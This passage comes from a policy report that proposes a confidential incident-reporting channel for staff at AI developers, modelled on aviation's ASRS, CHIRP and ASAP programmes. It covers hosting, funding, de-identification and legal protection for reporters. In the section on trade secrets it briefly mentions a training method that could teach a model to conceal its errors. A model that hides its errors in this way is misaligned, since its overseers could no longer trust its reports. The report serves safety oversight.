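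Lack of money looks like the more serious threat. NASA estimates that an earlier five-year contract, from around 2016, was worth up to $33.9 million, and that the current one, which began in April 2024 and also covers the railway system, is worth up to $38.4 million. The maximum rose by 13 per cent while American prices rose by roughly 30 per cent. Actual spending may be lower than these maximums, but the programme doesn't appear to have money to spare.

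In May 2025 NASA asked for public comments on its reporting forms, and some of the system's users feared that cuts were coming. Federal agencies must periodically renew approval for the forms they use to collect information from the public. AOPA said it had been told that this review was routine, but still urged its members to comment.

NASA received 640 comments and reported overwhelming support. Several people wrote that they trusted NASA because it kept reports confidential and had no part in enforcement. People who comment on a federal form are hardly typical, but they are probably similar to the people a voluntary system depends on. Others asked for a form that worked better on phones, and NASA replied that it and the FAA were considering this, "pending resource availability".

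The feared closure had not happened by mid-2026. The first two years of the current contract ended on 8 April, but ASRS kept taking reports that month and published its newsletter in June. Pilots could still reasonably worry, because the system has no income of its own and depends on two agencies continuing to agree that it is worth the money.

### Regulators and non-regulators in nine industries

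*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, looks at who receives incident reports in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care.

Regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems for companies. They also receive many reports from the public and product users, which can make products safer, particularly if the regulator can act on them. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to run non-punitive systems meant for learning. Wei and Heim say such agencies may do this better because reporters have less to fear from them and the agencies have less to lose from the reports. A regulator may prefer not to hear about problems that make its own supervision look poor.

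Wei and Heim also found that systems rarely try to combine learning with accountability for companies, because the two purposes need opposite designs. If a regulator invites people to confess and also fines them, they stop confessing. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. By this reasoning, California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives the reports that SB 53 requires, would be a poor choice to also run a confidential channel.

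Independent databases of AI incidents already exist, but Wei and Heim think these databases lack industry support and often lack the details needed for learning. Most of the leading contributors to the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society. Eight of the nine industries have something more than independent databases. A host therefore needs both independence from government and industry and people inside the companies who will send it information that hasn't appeared in the news.

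The study shows which arrangements are common and offers plausible reasons for them. It does not show that changing the operator would change the results, because Wei and Heim chose industries with established systems and reviewed existing writing about them. Aviation itself has an important counterexample, in which many pilots report to programmes run by their own airlines, with the FAA as a party to the arrangement. NASA explains that these programmes generally rest on a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union.

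Pilots can accept such an arrangement because their union has negotiated the terms and can object if anyone breaks them. Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has virtually no unions. They give this as one reason to doubt that aviation's voluntary systems are the right model for AI, along with competition between developers and the wide range of industries where AI can do harm. The absence of unions strengthens the case for an independent operator, since nobody else would defend a reporter. It also leaves open who would represent AI workers on an advisory committee.

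### The proposals for a hub at NIST

The most developed American proposals would put a reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) called on Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub there. Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public could report anything from discriminatory software to AI assistance with biological weapons.

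Their case for NIST starts from the comparison with NASA. NIST cannot punish anyone and works closely with companies on standards. It also has related experience from running the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software security flaws. They considered CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, as an alternative, but saw no reason to think it had the expertise to deal with discrimination or weapons risks.

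Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that nearly 300 leading companies belong to NIST's AI safety consortium. He presents these relationships as a reason for reporters to trust the hub. They may reassure a company deciding whether to disclose a failure, but an engineer who wants to report something her employer would rather keep quiet might trust the hub less because of them.

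Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, at least three times the cost of processing ASRS reports. They based the lower figure on the initial funding of NIST's AI Safety Institute and the upper one on the budget of a mandatory reporting programme for cyberattacks, rather than on an estimate of the hub's staffing needs. The hub would also do much more than a channel for people at AI developers. They left open where the money would come from.

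They argue that an act of Congress would give the hub security that privately run databases lack. A law would help, but Congress could leave it in place and still cut the hub's budget. Congress did not pass either of two 2024 bills that would have moved in this direction. One would have set up a public database of AI incidents, and the other would have required a report on how to establish one.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus gives CAISI more of the knowledge needed to understand a report about a serious danger, but also brings it closer to agencies that some people filing reports would not want to deal with.

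### Would people trust a body close to the security agencies?

Under the 2024 proposal, hub staff could share information on credible threats with the leaders of the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense. They might also pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the law. Croxton and colleagues say the hub should take steps to limit retribution against organisations that volunteer information. They also want contributors to be able to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and employees to have legal protection against retaliation.

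These are real safeguards, but aviation's promise is plainer. Apart from reports of accidents and crimes, the FAA will not seek any information that could identify a person in an ASRS report, and NASA will not release it. NIST's inability to fine anyone matters little if a hub passes its reports to enforcement agencies without an equally firm rule.

An engineer on a work visa may want to report that she left a monitoring tool switched off. The Department of Homeland Security handles immigration, so even if she is sincerely promised that it will never see her name, she has to decide whether to risk her right to stay in the country on that promise. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so this could discourage a large share of the people the channel most needs to hear from. Others may object to helping the military.

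On the other hand, some reports would contain information that a small charity should not keep on its computers. A description of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could be dangerous in itself. Governments have secure networks and staff with security clearances, and a hostile state would probably find a charity with 15 employees easier to hack than a federal agency.

Aviation faced a milder version of this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when ASRS began receiving more reports about security. According to Connell, NASA found them too sensitive for its ordinary methods and proposed a separate system with stronger protections. An AI channel could similarly handle most reports itself and arrange for a secure government office to take dangerous technical details, without the reporter's name. It would need to tell people about this arrangement before they filed.

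### Comparing the candidates

The ratings below are judgements about each type of host as it would probably operate in the United States. None of the five could fine a developer or suspend anyone's licence, so the enforcement column mainly rates how close each host is to someone who could punish a reporter.

| Candidate | Enforcement power | Ties to developers | Ability to hold secrets | Staff | Secure funding |
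|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI centre | None, but may work with agencies that have it | Close, since it depends on their cooperation | Strong on dangerous technical details; some reporters would doubt that their names were safe | Knows AI; less used to confidential interviews | Depends on Congress and on each administration's priorities |
| NASA or another non-regulatory agency | None | Weak | NASA has an exceptional record of protecting reporters | NASA knows confidential reporting but would have to hire AI specialists | Needs another agency to pay, as the FAA does |
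| A charity on CHIRP's lines | None | Depends on its donors and trustees | Can keep names out of government files, but courts may order disclosure, and security is expensive | Would start from nothing | Poor, unless donors commit money for years ahead |
| A university | None | Often close, through research grants and graduates' jobs | Used to protecting research subjects; public universities must also follow open-records laws | Plenty of expertise, but high turnover | Usually short grants |
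| An industry consortium | None in law, but its members employ the reporters | It belongs to them | Good at protecting companies' secrets, less credible at protecting employees from companies | Best access to people who know current systems | Easy for members to provide and easy to withdraw |

NASA's record justifies including it in the table. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the confidentiality of ASRS while NASA had managed it, and no other candidate has comparable evidence. But NASA already knew about aviation when it took on aviation reports, and it would have to learn about AI training from scratch. It would also need a federal agency willing to pay, and there is no AI regulator to fill the FAA's role.

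A consortium is the weakest choice for reports from individuals. NASA lists the known weaknesses of company-run reporting systems: fear of legal liability can distort investigations, reporters may hold back, and managers may be tempted to suppress information that makes the company look bad. A consortium would at least share lessons among its members, which a single company's system would not. But its managers would still work for or answer to the employers that reporters were worried about.

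A university would be better suited to studying the reports than to holding them. Stanford hosts the National Performance of Dams Program, and Wei and Heim cite its collection of dam incidents as an example of a database supported by both industry and government. But dam engineers contribute case records and technical documents, while an AI channel would collect admissions from people who might lose their jobs if their names came out.

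That leaves a charity as the best place to keep the names and original reports, provided its founders solve the funding problem first. It could hire people with ASRS or CHIRP experience to run the process, and agree in writing with NIST or another agency on who would receive its warnings and what the recipients would do with them. A charity would find it harder than NASA did to get officials to respond, which is a good reason to settle that agreement before it opens.

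Developers could easily afford to fund the channel. If five of them split an annual budget of $5 million equally, each would pay $1 million, far less than it spends on computing. But a developer might stop paying after an embarrassing warning. To prevent this, they could all pay five years in advance, with no right to a refund, into a fund that the trustees control. A government grant could cover part of the budget, so that neither the companies nor the state could close the channel alone.

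If foundations paid for the channel, a sceptical engineer might see it as part of a campaign, because many foundations that support AI safety work also take positions on how governments should regulate AI. Capping the share of funding from any one source and publishing a list of donors would help. Whatever the mix of funders, none should be able to read an original report or choose the director, and current employees of the developers should not form a majority of the trustees.

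## Taking in reports and removing identities

Whoever runs an AI reporting channel will hold, at least for a few days, a list of people who have admitted mistakes or criticised their employer's practices. ASRS and CHIRP both try to get rid of such lists as soon as they have the information they need from the reporters.

### One report's path through ASRS

Suppose a first officer turns onto the wrong taxiway at night because a painted marking has worn away, and then fills in the ASRS form. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has spaces for a name, an address and telephone numbers. The rest covers flying experience, weather, the aircraft and what happened. On the version Hooey showed in 2021, reporters give the aircraft's type but not its registration or flight number, so the removal of identities begins before NASA receives the report.

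ASRS stamps the report with the date and time it arrived. Two analysts then screen it within the five working days that NASA allows, or within three according to Hooey. If the first officer had described an accident or a crime, the analysts would pass the report on with the name attached. Otherwise they check it against seven categories of problem that need immediate action, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, and decide how much more work it needs.

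The captain and the controller may also have filed reports. Analysts match reports of the same event by details such as place and time, so they have to combine them before blurring or removing those details.

If something in the report is unclear, an analyst may telephone the first officer to ask, for instance, whether the taxiway lights were on. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites figures from 1979, when about 16 per cent of reports needed a call and analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters. So roughly one report in nine led to a conversation.

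NASA then sends the stamped strip back to the first officer as proof of filing and keeps no copy. That proof can matter a good deal to a pilot under FAA investigation.

In the system's first three years, Eisenbraun explains, the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular incident. In a check of queries from 1978, 175 out of about 3,300 matched a report. The FAA could tell from a match that someone involved had talked to NASA. Since 1979, reporters have had to prove that they filed, so NASA doesn't need to keep records to answer such queries. An AI reporting channel should likewise leave the only receipt with the reporter.

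Removing the strip is easier than removing identifying details from the story, which may mention a captain's name, an airline or an unusual route. Analysts go through the story by hand, because a detail that is harmless in one report may identify someone in another. They remove the names of people and companies, make dates and times less exact, and often replace the airport's name with the code "ZZZ".

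A warning has to keep some details to be useful. In 2023 ASRS sent a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Nobody could have made that fix if the notice had replaced the airport's name with "ZZZ".

Analysts also code the reports they study in detail, using a fixed set of categories, so that researchers can later find every record about, say, airport markings. A final check catches coding errors before the record enters the public database. Only about 7 per cent of reports reached the database in 2018, according to AOPA. ASRS keeps a broad classification of all the others. It destroys the originals, both paper and electronic. In 1980, it did so within 45 days of entering a report into the computer.

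The aviation community once insisted on removing even more. The main pilots' and operators' organisations would not recommend the system to their members until the FAA agreed to keep airline names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. The make and model stayed out until 1995, according to the FAA. Until then, a researcher who suspected that pilots of one type of aircraft kept reaching for the wrong switch could not simply search for that type.

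De-identification protects reporters from the regulator and the public more than from their employers. Most ASRS reports come through the airlines' own safety programmes, so the employer has usually seen the report before NASA has. The clean record that the FAA claims for the system is therefore weaker evidence that it can keep secrets from employers, which is the protection people at AI developers would need most.

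### What CHIRP keeps, and when it asks permission

CHIRP acknowledges each report and gives it a reference number. As far as possible, its staff then go over the report with the reporter by email, letter or telephone to make sure they have understood it. CHIRP says only the staff member handling a report knows who sent it. Reporters have to give an email address, partly to keep out automated spam.

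The staff then agree with the reporter on what should happen next. They approach an employer or a regulator only with the reporter's consent, and CHIRP promises in *What we do* that even then they share only de-identified information. They also need the reporter's consent to publish. Staff remove the name, place of work and location before the advisory boards see the report.

CHIRP's first air transport newsletter of 2026 describes a pilot's complaint that an airline's reporting app kept losing safety reports, including one with technical details that the pilot could not rewrite from memory. CHIRP raised the complaint with the airline, which replied and offered to speak to the pilot directly. Because CHIRP was the intermediary, the pilot was able to decline without the airline learning who had complained.

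Reporters can't give meaningful consent unless they understand how much their story could reveal. In the same newsletter, a pilot described boarding passengers in a hot climate while the aircraft's auxiliary power unit, the small engine that can run the air conditioning on the ground, was broken. The cabin had reached the high thirties Celsius, and an elderly passenger later showed symptoms of a heart attack. CHIRP printed no name, airline or airport, but the airline could probably find the flight by comparing its maintenance and medical records. Whoever runs a reporting programme should explain this risk before asking a reporter to agree to publication.

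Once the case is over, CHIRP checks that the reporter is content with the outcome, then deletes all personal details. It keeps the de-identified report and the reference number. After that, CHIRP cannot contact the reporter, but the reporter can contact CHIRP by quoting the number. The CAA, which receives anonymised summaries of the trends, describes the same deletion in its *Services provided by CHIRP*.

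CHIRP has to keep reporters' names until it has finished pressing for an answer, which may take a long time if an airline is slow to reply. Until then, a hacker or a court could obtain them. An AI channel that followed up individual cases would run the same risk, but one that only collected lessons could delete names within days.

### Why neither system is anonymous

CHIRP does not normally accept anonymous reports because it cannot validate them, according to its *Aviation Programme*. NASA describes its reporters' identities as "confidential, and ultimately, anonymous". This is also true of CHIRP, although CHIRP needs the name for longer because it also has to obtain consent.

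An AI reporting channel would have a further reason to stay in touch with reporters, who usually know better than any analyst which details would identify them. An analyst cannot know that only one person on a team works on Sundays, or that only one team member objected to a test in a meeting the week before. The channel's staff should therefore show the reporter the edited version before anyone else reads it.

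Some people will never give a name. The operator could offer them a secure mailbox that opens with a code, where analysts leave questions and the reporter can return to answer them. The code would work much like CHIRP's reference number, except that the reporter would use it from the start. However, analysts could not confirm that the reporter worked for a developer, and many reporters would probably never return to the mailbox. It would make sense to accept such reports but look for other evidence before relying on them.

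### Five developers and a small group of suspects

The placeholder "ZZZ" protects a pilot because it could stand for any of hundreds of airports. "A frontier developer" gives less protection because it could refer to only perhaps five companies. Naming a model, a test or a training run identifies the company immediately, and often the team as well.

Take the invented case of the monitoring tool that an engineer switched off during training and forgot to turn back on. Suppose that 1,000 people, spread evenly over five developers, could have seen a fault of this kind, and that the report contains three details:

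- The training run used a technique that only one of the five developers uses. That leaves 200 people.
- The tool was watching the model practise programming, which one in eight of those people works on. That leaves 25.
- The reporter found the fault while on call over a holiday weekend. If one in five of the team was on call, that leaves five.

The report contains no name, but a manager with the rota could talk to all five possible reporters in an afternoon. The company would also recognise its own training run, so its search would start with 200 people instead of 1,000.

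The United States has roughly 800,000 pilots, including students. Three details that narrowed the field just as much, to one person in 200, would leave 4,000 of them. If only an airline pilot could have written the report, 500 of a hypothetical 100,000 would remain. But a date and a flight number would identify the two pilots in the cockpit however many pilots the country had. A large profession protects people only after someone has removed such exact details, and in AI, removing them may still leave too few people to hide among.

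An analyst could edit the report about the monitoring tool like this:

| Original detail | Published version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The training technique | "A large training run" | Whether the fault is more likely with this technique |
| The tool was watching programming tasks | "A monitoring tool" | Which kinds of task went unwatched |
| A holiday weekend | "A period of low staffing" | The exact timing, though a likely cause remains |
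| The tool was off for two days | "More than a day" | A precise measure of how serious the lapse was |

An outsider reading the published version could again narrow the reporter down only to about 1,000 people. People who were on duty that weekend would probably still recognise the event, however it was edited. But if the company has already sent 300 employees an account of the failure, any of them could have written the report. The form should therefore include a question about how many people know of the event, and analysts should take particular care with a report when the answer is fewer than about 20.

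### Waiting until three developers have reported

One way to protect reporters and companies would be to publish a hazard only after people at three of the five developers had reported it, so that readers could not tie it to a single company. However, this rule would work badly for rare hazards.

Suppose that reports of a common hazard arrive at random, independently at each developer, at an average of two a year from each. In six months each developer's staff would send one report on average. The chance *p* that they send at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. The chance that at least three of the five developers are represented is then

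10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

where the terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five. This comes to about 74 per cent.

If a rare hazard produces one report from each developer every five years, *p* falls to 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 9.5 per cent, and the same formula gives about 0.7 per cent. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the number of developers required.

| Developers needed before publication | Common hazard: chance of publication within six months | Rare hazard: chance of publication within six months |
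|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 39% |
| Two | 94% | 7.5% |
| Three | 74% | 0.7% |

With a threshold of three, publication would take just under five months on average for the common hazard and almost four years for the rare one. For much of that time, the channel would hold at least one report of the rare hazard that it could not publish. A rule requiring reports from three airlines would have blocked publication of United's warning about the approach to Dulles unless two more airlines had reported the problem in the six weeks before TWA 514 crashed.

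The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all five developers use the same software, a fault in it might show up at several in the same month, and the rule would work better than calculated here. But a hazard from one company's own methods would never reach the threshold, however many of its employees reported it.

The rule could also expose the third reporter. If the channel published as soon as it received a report from a third developer, managers there could guess that one of their own people had just written in. A random delay would make that guess harder, but would hold the warning back even longer.

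ASRS can send an alert based on a single report. An AI channel should be able to do the same if its analysts can describe the hazard without details that identify the source and the reporter has seen the wording. For example, an alert that "monitoring tools can stay off unnoticed after maintenance" could go out after the first report. The threshold of three reports makes more sense for technical case studies, because they depend on details and a few months' delay does less harm.

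### Writing style and company records

Colleagues who read each other's messages every day may recognise a reporter by a favourite phrase or punctuation habit. A company could also compare a published report with its archive of internal messages, which language models have made easy. The simplest protection is for analysts to publish a summary in their own words and delete the original.

Deleting the reporter's own words loses some of what makes reports useful. A reporter who writes "I assumed the other team had checked" describes a different problem from one who writes "they told me it was done". If an analyst summarized both as "nobody checked", the difference would be lost. Analysts should record such causes as categories before they delete the text.

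When NASA asked for comments on its forms in 2025, one person recommended using large language models to summarise reports, while another warned that automated processing would harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. For an AI channel, sending a report to a commercial model could also put it on the servers of the reporter's own employer. The channel could run a model on its own computers, but with a few hundred reports a year, its analysts could do the rewriting by hand.

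Company records are harder to deal with because the channel has no control over them. A developer may be able to see who opened a document or visited the channel's website on a work laptop. If a published report gives a failure rate of 3.7 per cent, and nine people opened the file containing that figure, the company has nine suspects. Writing "a few per cent" would be safer but less useful to another developer trying to judge whether its own rate was normal.

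The channel should also tell people to file from their own devices, away from the company's network, and should refuse internal documents. NASA still accepts paper reports so that nobody is left out. An AI channel would have a different reason to accept them, since a handwritten letter posted from home leaves no trace on a company's network.

Delaying publication helps protect reporters' identities a little. System logs that could identify a reporter are usually kept for 90 days, so a report published after four months might appear once they are gone. But a developer worried about the theft of its models may keep logs for years, and an urgent hazard cannot wait four months.

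### Trade secrets

A pilot can describe a confusing taxiway without revealing anything an airline would want to hide from competitors, but an engineer explaining why a training run went wrong may have to describe a method that cost the company millions of dollars to develop. The company could fairly complain if this reached a rival through an advisory board, and it might use the complaint to find out who made the report.

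Most hazards can be described without revealing a developer's secrets. For example, a report can describe a monitor that failed to restart after maintenance without saying what the model was learning. This is harder when the training method itself is the hazard, such as a way of rewarding a model that unintentionally teaches it to conceal errors. If analysts remove the method from the report, other developers cannot tell whether they use it too. Analysts could instead describe the symptom and suggest a test for it, which other developers could run on their own models without learning how the first one was trained.

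In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This does not cover someone who tells a charity about an honest mistake. Congress could extend the protection to a recognised safety channel. Until it does, the form should tell people to leave out code and exact technical settings, and analysts should destroy any secrets that arrive anyway. The analysts could not then consult those details if a similar report came in a year later.

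### Court orders and public-records requests

A developer might sue an unknown employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement and ask a court to order the reporting channel to reveal the employee's name. The rule that protects ASRS reporters restricts only what the FAA may do with their reports, and does not mention lawsuits by employers. If a court asked NASA for a reporter's name, NASA's best answer would be that it no longer has it.

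An AI channel could give the same answer only if it deleted names on a fixed schedule, because destroying a record after someone has demanded it in a lawsuit can be illegal. This is a strong reason to delete the name soon after the first conversation, even if the case stays open. The reporter could still use a reference number to find out what happened, but analysts could not call the reporter with later questions.

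Laws written for another purpose can also override promises of confidentiality. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes how workplace health and safety bodies in Canada gained access to pilots' safety reports without the pilots' consent, though the pilots had filed them assuming they would stay confidential. A charity's promise to AI workers would be just as weak against a law that gave someone else the right to read their reports.

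Only a statute could fully close this gap, by barring courts and agencies from demanding the channel's reports except in narrow circumstances. But a person injured by an AI system could then not use the reports to show that the developer's staff had known about the danger. The statute should therefore protect only what the channel holds and let courts demand the company's own records of the same event.

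A channel run by a government agency would also face public-records requests. NASA relies on the exemptions for internal government deliberations and personal privacy in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The FAA (2003) issued a separate order to protect from public disclosure the information it receives through airlines' own reporting programmes.

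Airports lack such protection. At a Senate hearing reported by the aviation news site AVweb, Todd Hauptli, head of the American Association of Airport Executives, said that others are sometimes reluctant to share safety information with airports because public-records laws might force the airports to release it. An airport may therefore not learn that one of its signs is bad, even though it could easily replace it. His association wants Congress to forbid airports to disclose such information except to certain operators certified by the FAA.

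A hub at NIST would need a similar law before it took any reports. A charity is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but anything it sends to a federal agency can become a record the public can request. The charity should therefore send agencies only warnings with identities removed, and keep its correspondence with reporters private.

Secrecy of this kind can also protect officials who ignore a warning. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the original reports confidential but publish the de-identified warnings and the replies to them. A journalist could then find out that an agency had known about a hazard for a year and done nothing, without learning who had reported it.

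## Protecting the people who report

Removing names from a report does not help a pilot if someone else saw the mistake. A controller can see on radar that an aeroplane has climbed past its assigned altitude, and the FAA can open a case without the ASRS report. Reporters therefore also need protection that works when their names are known. In the United States, the FAA provides this protection, and many airlines also provide it to their employees.

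### What the FAA promises

Pilots tend to call all of this "immunity", but two documents protect them in different ways.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. But if a pilot files a report and a controller also reports the event, the FAA can still pursue the pilot using the controller's evidence.

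Under Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA may still find that a pilot who filed a report broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets four conditions. The FAA reasons that filing a report indicates a "constructive attitude", which will tend to prevent future violations. The waiver does not mention revocation, a heavier penalty.

The ban on using reports is a regulation, while the waiver is set out in a circular, which is guidance and, by its own terms, lacks the force of law. The FAA could therefore weaken the waiver more easily than the ban.

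Suppose a controller reports two private pilots, Adams and Baker, for separate violations. The table applies the four conditions to each of them.

| Condition | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate | Met. He misread his altimeter and flew 1,000 feet too high | Probably not met. He decided not to read the notices for his route and flew into closed airspace |
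| It involved no crime or accident, and no FAA action that shows a lack of qualification or competence | Met | Met |
| The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years | Met | Not met. The FAA found against him three years ago |
| The pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it | Met. He filed on day 3 and has the stamped identification strip to prove it | Not met. He filed on day 12, though he knew on the day |

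The FAA can find that both men broke the rules, but it can punish only Baker, because failing any one of the conditions is enough to lose the waiver. If the FAA finds against Adams, he cannot use the waiver again for five years. He can still file reports during that time, and the FAA still cannot use them against him.

In 1976 the FAA could not discipline anyone over an incident unless it asked NASA about that incident within 45 days. Under the 1979 rules, it could act whenever it learned of a violation from an independent source. Anyone with a violation since the programme began was ineligible for the waiver, and the ten-day reporting deadline always ran from the violation itself. The present rules are more lenient on the last two points.

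### When a mistake counts as inadvertent

Most of the argument has been about the first condition. The leading decision is *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

On the night of 31 July 1979, Captain Lowell Ferguson was in command of a Western Airlines Boeing 737 bound for Sheridan, Wyoming. The flight was 35 minutes late, and the crew accepted a more direct route that passed over the airport at Buffalo, Wyoming. Neither pilot had flown into Sheridan before, but each thought the other had. They saw runway lights and landed at Buffalo. Ferguson realised the mistake when the nose wheel sank into the ground beyond the runway.

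A pilot with over 12,000 hours of flying experience and a clean record landed at the wrong airport. He filed his NASA report on time, according to the aviation magazine Twin & Turbine (2017), but the FAA suspended his certificate for 60 days. He argued that the violation was inadvertent, since everyone agreed that he had not meant to land there.

The court disagreed, reasoning that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a "purposeful choice", even when the person did not want the consequences. Someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table has not. A pilot who misreads an instrument has acted inadvertently, but one who chooses not to look at it has not. The court viewed all of Ferguson's lapses as choices: he had studied the chart too little, had not used the radio aids that would have identified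 the airport, and had let the first officer land when company rules required him to do it himself.

The court also deferred to the agencies, asking only whether it was reasonable for them to read the circular as meaning that reckless conduct could not be inadvertent. But the reasoning about choices is much broader than that reading, because almost any omission can look like a choice afterwards. Ferguson may not have thought of checking the radio aids, since he believed he could see the airport.

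Twin & Turbine reports that the FAA usually relies on this case when it refuses a waiver. Reigel (2011), in *NTSB Rejects ASRP Waiver Of Sanction For D.C. ADIZ Incursion*, describes a pilot who lost the waiver after flying into the restricted zone around Washington, because the NTSB decided that the violation was not inadvertent. Pilots have to prove that a violation was inadvertent. In Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a pilot blamed faulty equipment for not following an instruction to climb to 11,000 feet. He had filed his report on time, but a judge upheld a 45-day suspension because he had not shown that the violation was inadvertent. The pilot appealed.

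The waiver best suits a pilot who tried to comply but misunderstood. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes his own case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another transmission drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought he was cleared into a block of airspace when the controller had told him to remain clear of it. He clipped the corner of the airspace, reported it to NASA and received the limited immunity.

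An AI reporting channel that used the word "inadvertent" would inherit this problem. An engineer who switches off a monitoring tool to fix a fault and forgets to turn it back on has probably acted inadvertently. If she leaves it off for an extra hour because the training run is behind schedule, she has made a deliberate choice, so her act is not inadvertent. Other developers could learn more from the second case, because people everywhere face schedule pressure. It would be better to protect every good-faith report except one that reveals recklessness or intent to harm, and to define recklessness as ignoring a danger that the person knew about or that was obvious.

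### How much the waiver explains

Many reports to ASRS come from people who had no penalty to avoid. About 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with infractions, according to AOPA's profile of Linda Connell, the former director of ASRS. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* says that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, but some of the people who filed the remaining reports would presumably have done so without it. The share of reports that depend on the waiver could therefore be well below 58 per cent.

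The programme's first months suggest that a waiver isn't enough either. The FAA's 1975 circular already waived some penalties in return for a timely written report, as the Ninth Circuit recounts. Yet after six months the FAA had received no reports, according to AOPA. Connell recalls that the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one receiving reports. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, also fought what Connell calls a "significant bureaucratic battle" for strong immunity. Reports began to arrive once pilots had both a waiver and an independent recipient, so we cannot tell from this history which mattered more.

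### What protects CHIRP's reporters

CHIRP is a charity, so it has no penalties to waive and cannot bind the CAA or an airline. Its reporters rely first on CHIRP keeping their names secret and on their right to stop it from contacting their employer.

British law adds some protection through what aviation calls "just culture". Under this principle, organisations should not punish people for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but should not tolerate gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. Under Regulation 376/2014, an EU law that the United Kingdom kept after leaving, an airline may not treat workers badly because of information in a safety report, whether they wrote the report or are mentioned in it. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

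This threshold is more generous than the one in *Ferguson*. A captain who chose a visual approach at night without checking the radio aids might lose the American waiver because he made a choice, but he would lose the British protection only if he severely disregarded the risk. The British rule also restrains the employer, while section 91.25 restrains only the FAA.

However, the regulation protects reports to the occurrence systems it governs, which airlines and the CAA run. It is less clear that it covers a letter to CHIRP, an independent charity, so a pilot who has also told the airline is more clearly protected. British employment law separately protects workers who disclose a danger to their employer or to an official body on a statutory list, which includes the CAA. Parliament could add an AI reporting channel to that list.

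### Agreements between airlines, unions and the FAA

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) also protects American airline staff. In each programme, an airline, its employees and the FAA agree in writing on how to treat safety reports. The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the terms.

An employee reports to the airline's own programme, and a committee reviews the report. The committee has one member from each party, normally a manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. They decide by consensus, meaning that each member can accept the decision even if they would have preferred a different one. If they cannot agree on whether to accept a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

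When the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The committee may ask for a corrective step, such as retraining or counselling, which should not appear in the employee's personnel file. If the employee does not complete it, the committee excludes the report, and the FAA can investigate.

The committee also excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of anything that seems to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The company and the FAA can use the whole report as evidence in cases of crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification. In cases of recklessness, the FAA may learn the basic facts and start its own investigation, but neither the FAA nor the company may use the report itself to punish its author.

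This restriction on the employer is the part an AI channel needs most, but the company can still discipline someone using information it found independently. In a cockpit there may be little such information. An AI developer's systems probably log who switched off a monitor and when, so the company could nearly always say it had found out for itself. A rule that covered only the report would give an AI engineer very little protection. She would also need a promise that the company won't discipline her for the mistake itself.

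The programmes depend on goodwill, because any party can leave at any time and for any reason. The airline can decline a change that the committee recommends, although the programme's database then records why. Small procedural rules help to keep one side from taking over. For example, American Airlines' *Tech Ops ASAP ERC Policies and Procedures Guide* (2024), which covers maintenance staff, requires the committee's representatives to agree unanimously to any revision of the guide.

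According to NASA slides from 2016, 110 airlines and other operators had 254 of these programmes, including 104 for pilots and 70 for maintenance staff. The programmes now supply most of what ASRS receives, since airlines forward about 85 per cent of its reports. NASA's estimate does not name ASAP, but its briefing describes the electronic transfers as ASAP data. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, calls ASRS the largest central collection of these reports.

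Air traffic controllers are the closest parallel to people at AI developers, because the FAA both employs and regulates most of them. They have their own programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, and its terms apply to them instead of the waiver in Advisory Circular 00-46. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers sent 1,689 reports directly to ASRS in 2006, the most in any year of the decade or so it examined. In 2010, after a year of transition, they filed 8,474 through the new programme. Direct reports fell to 56 in 2011.

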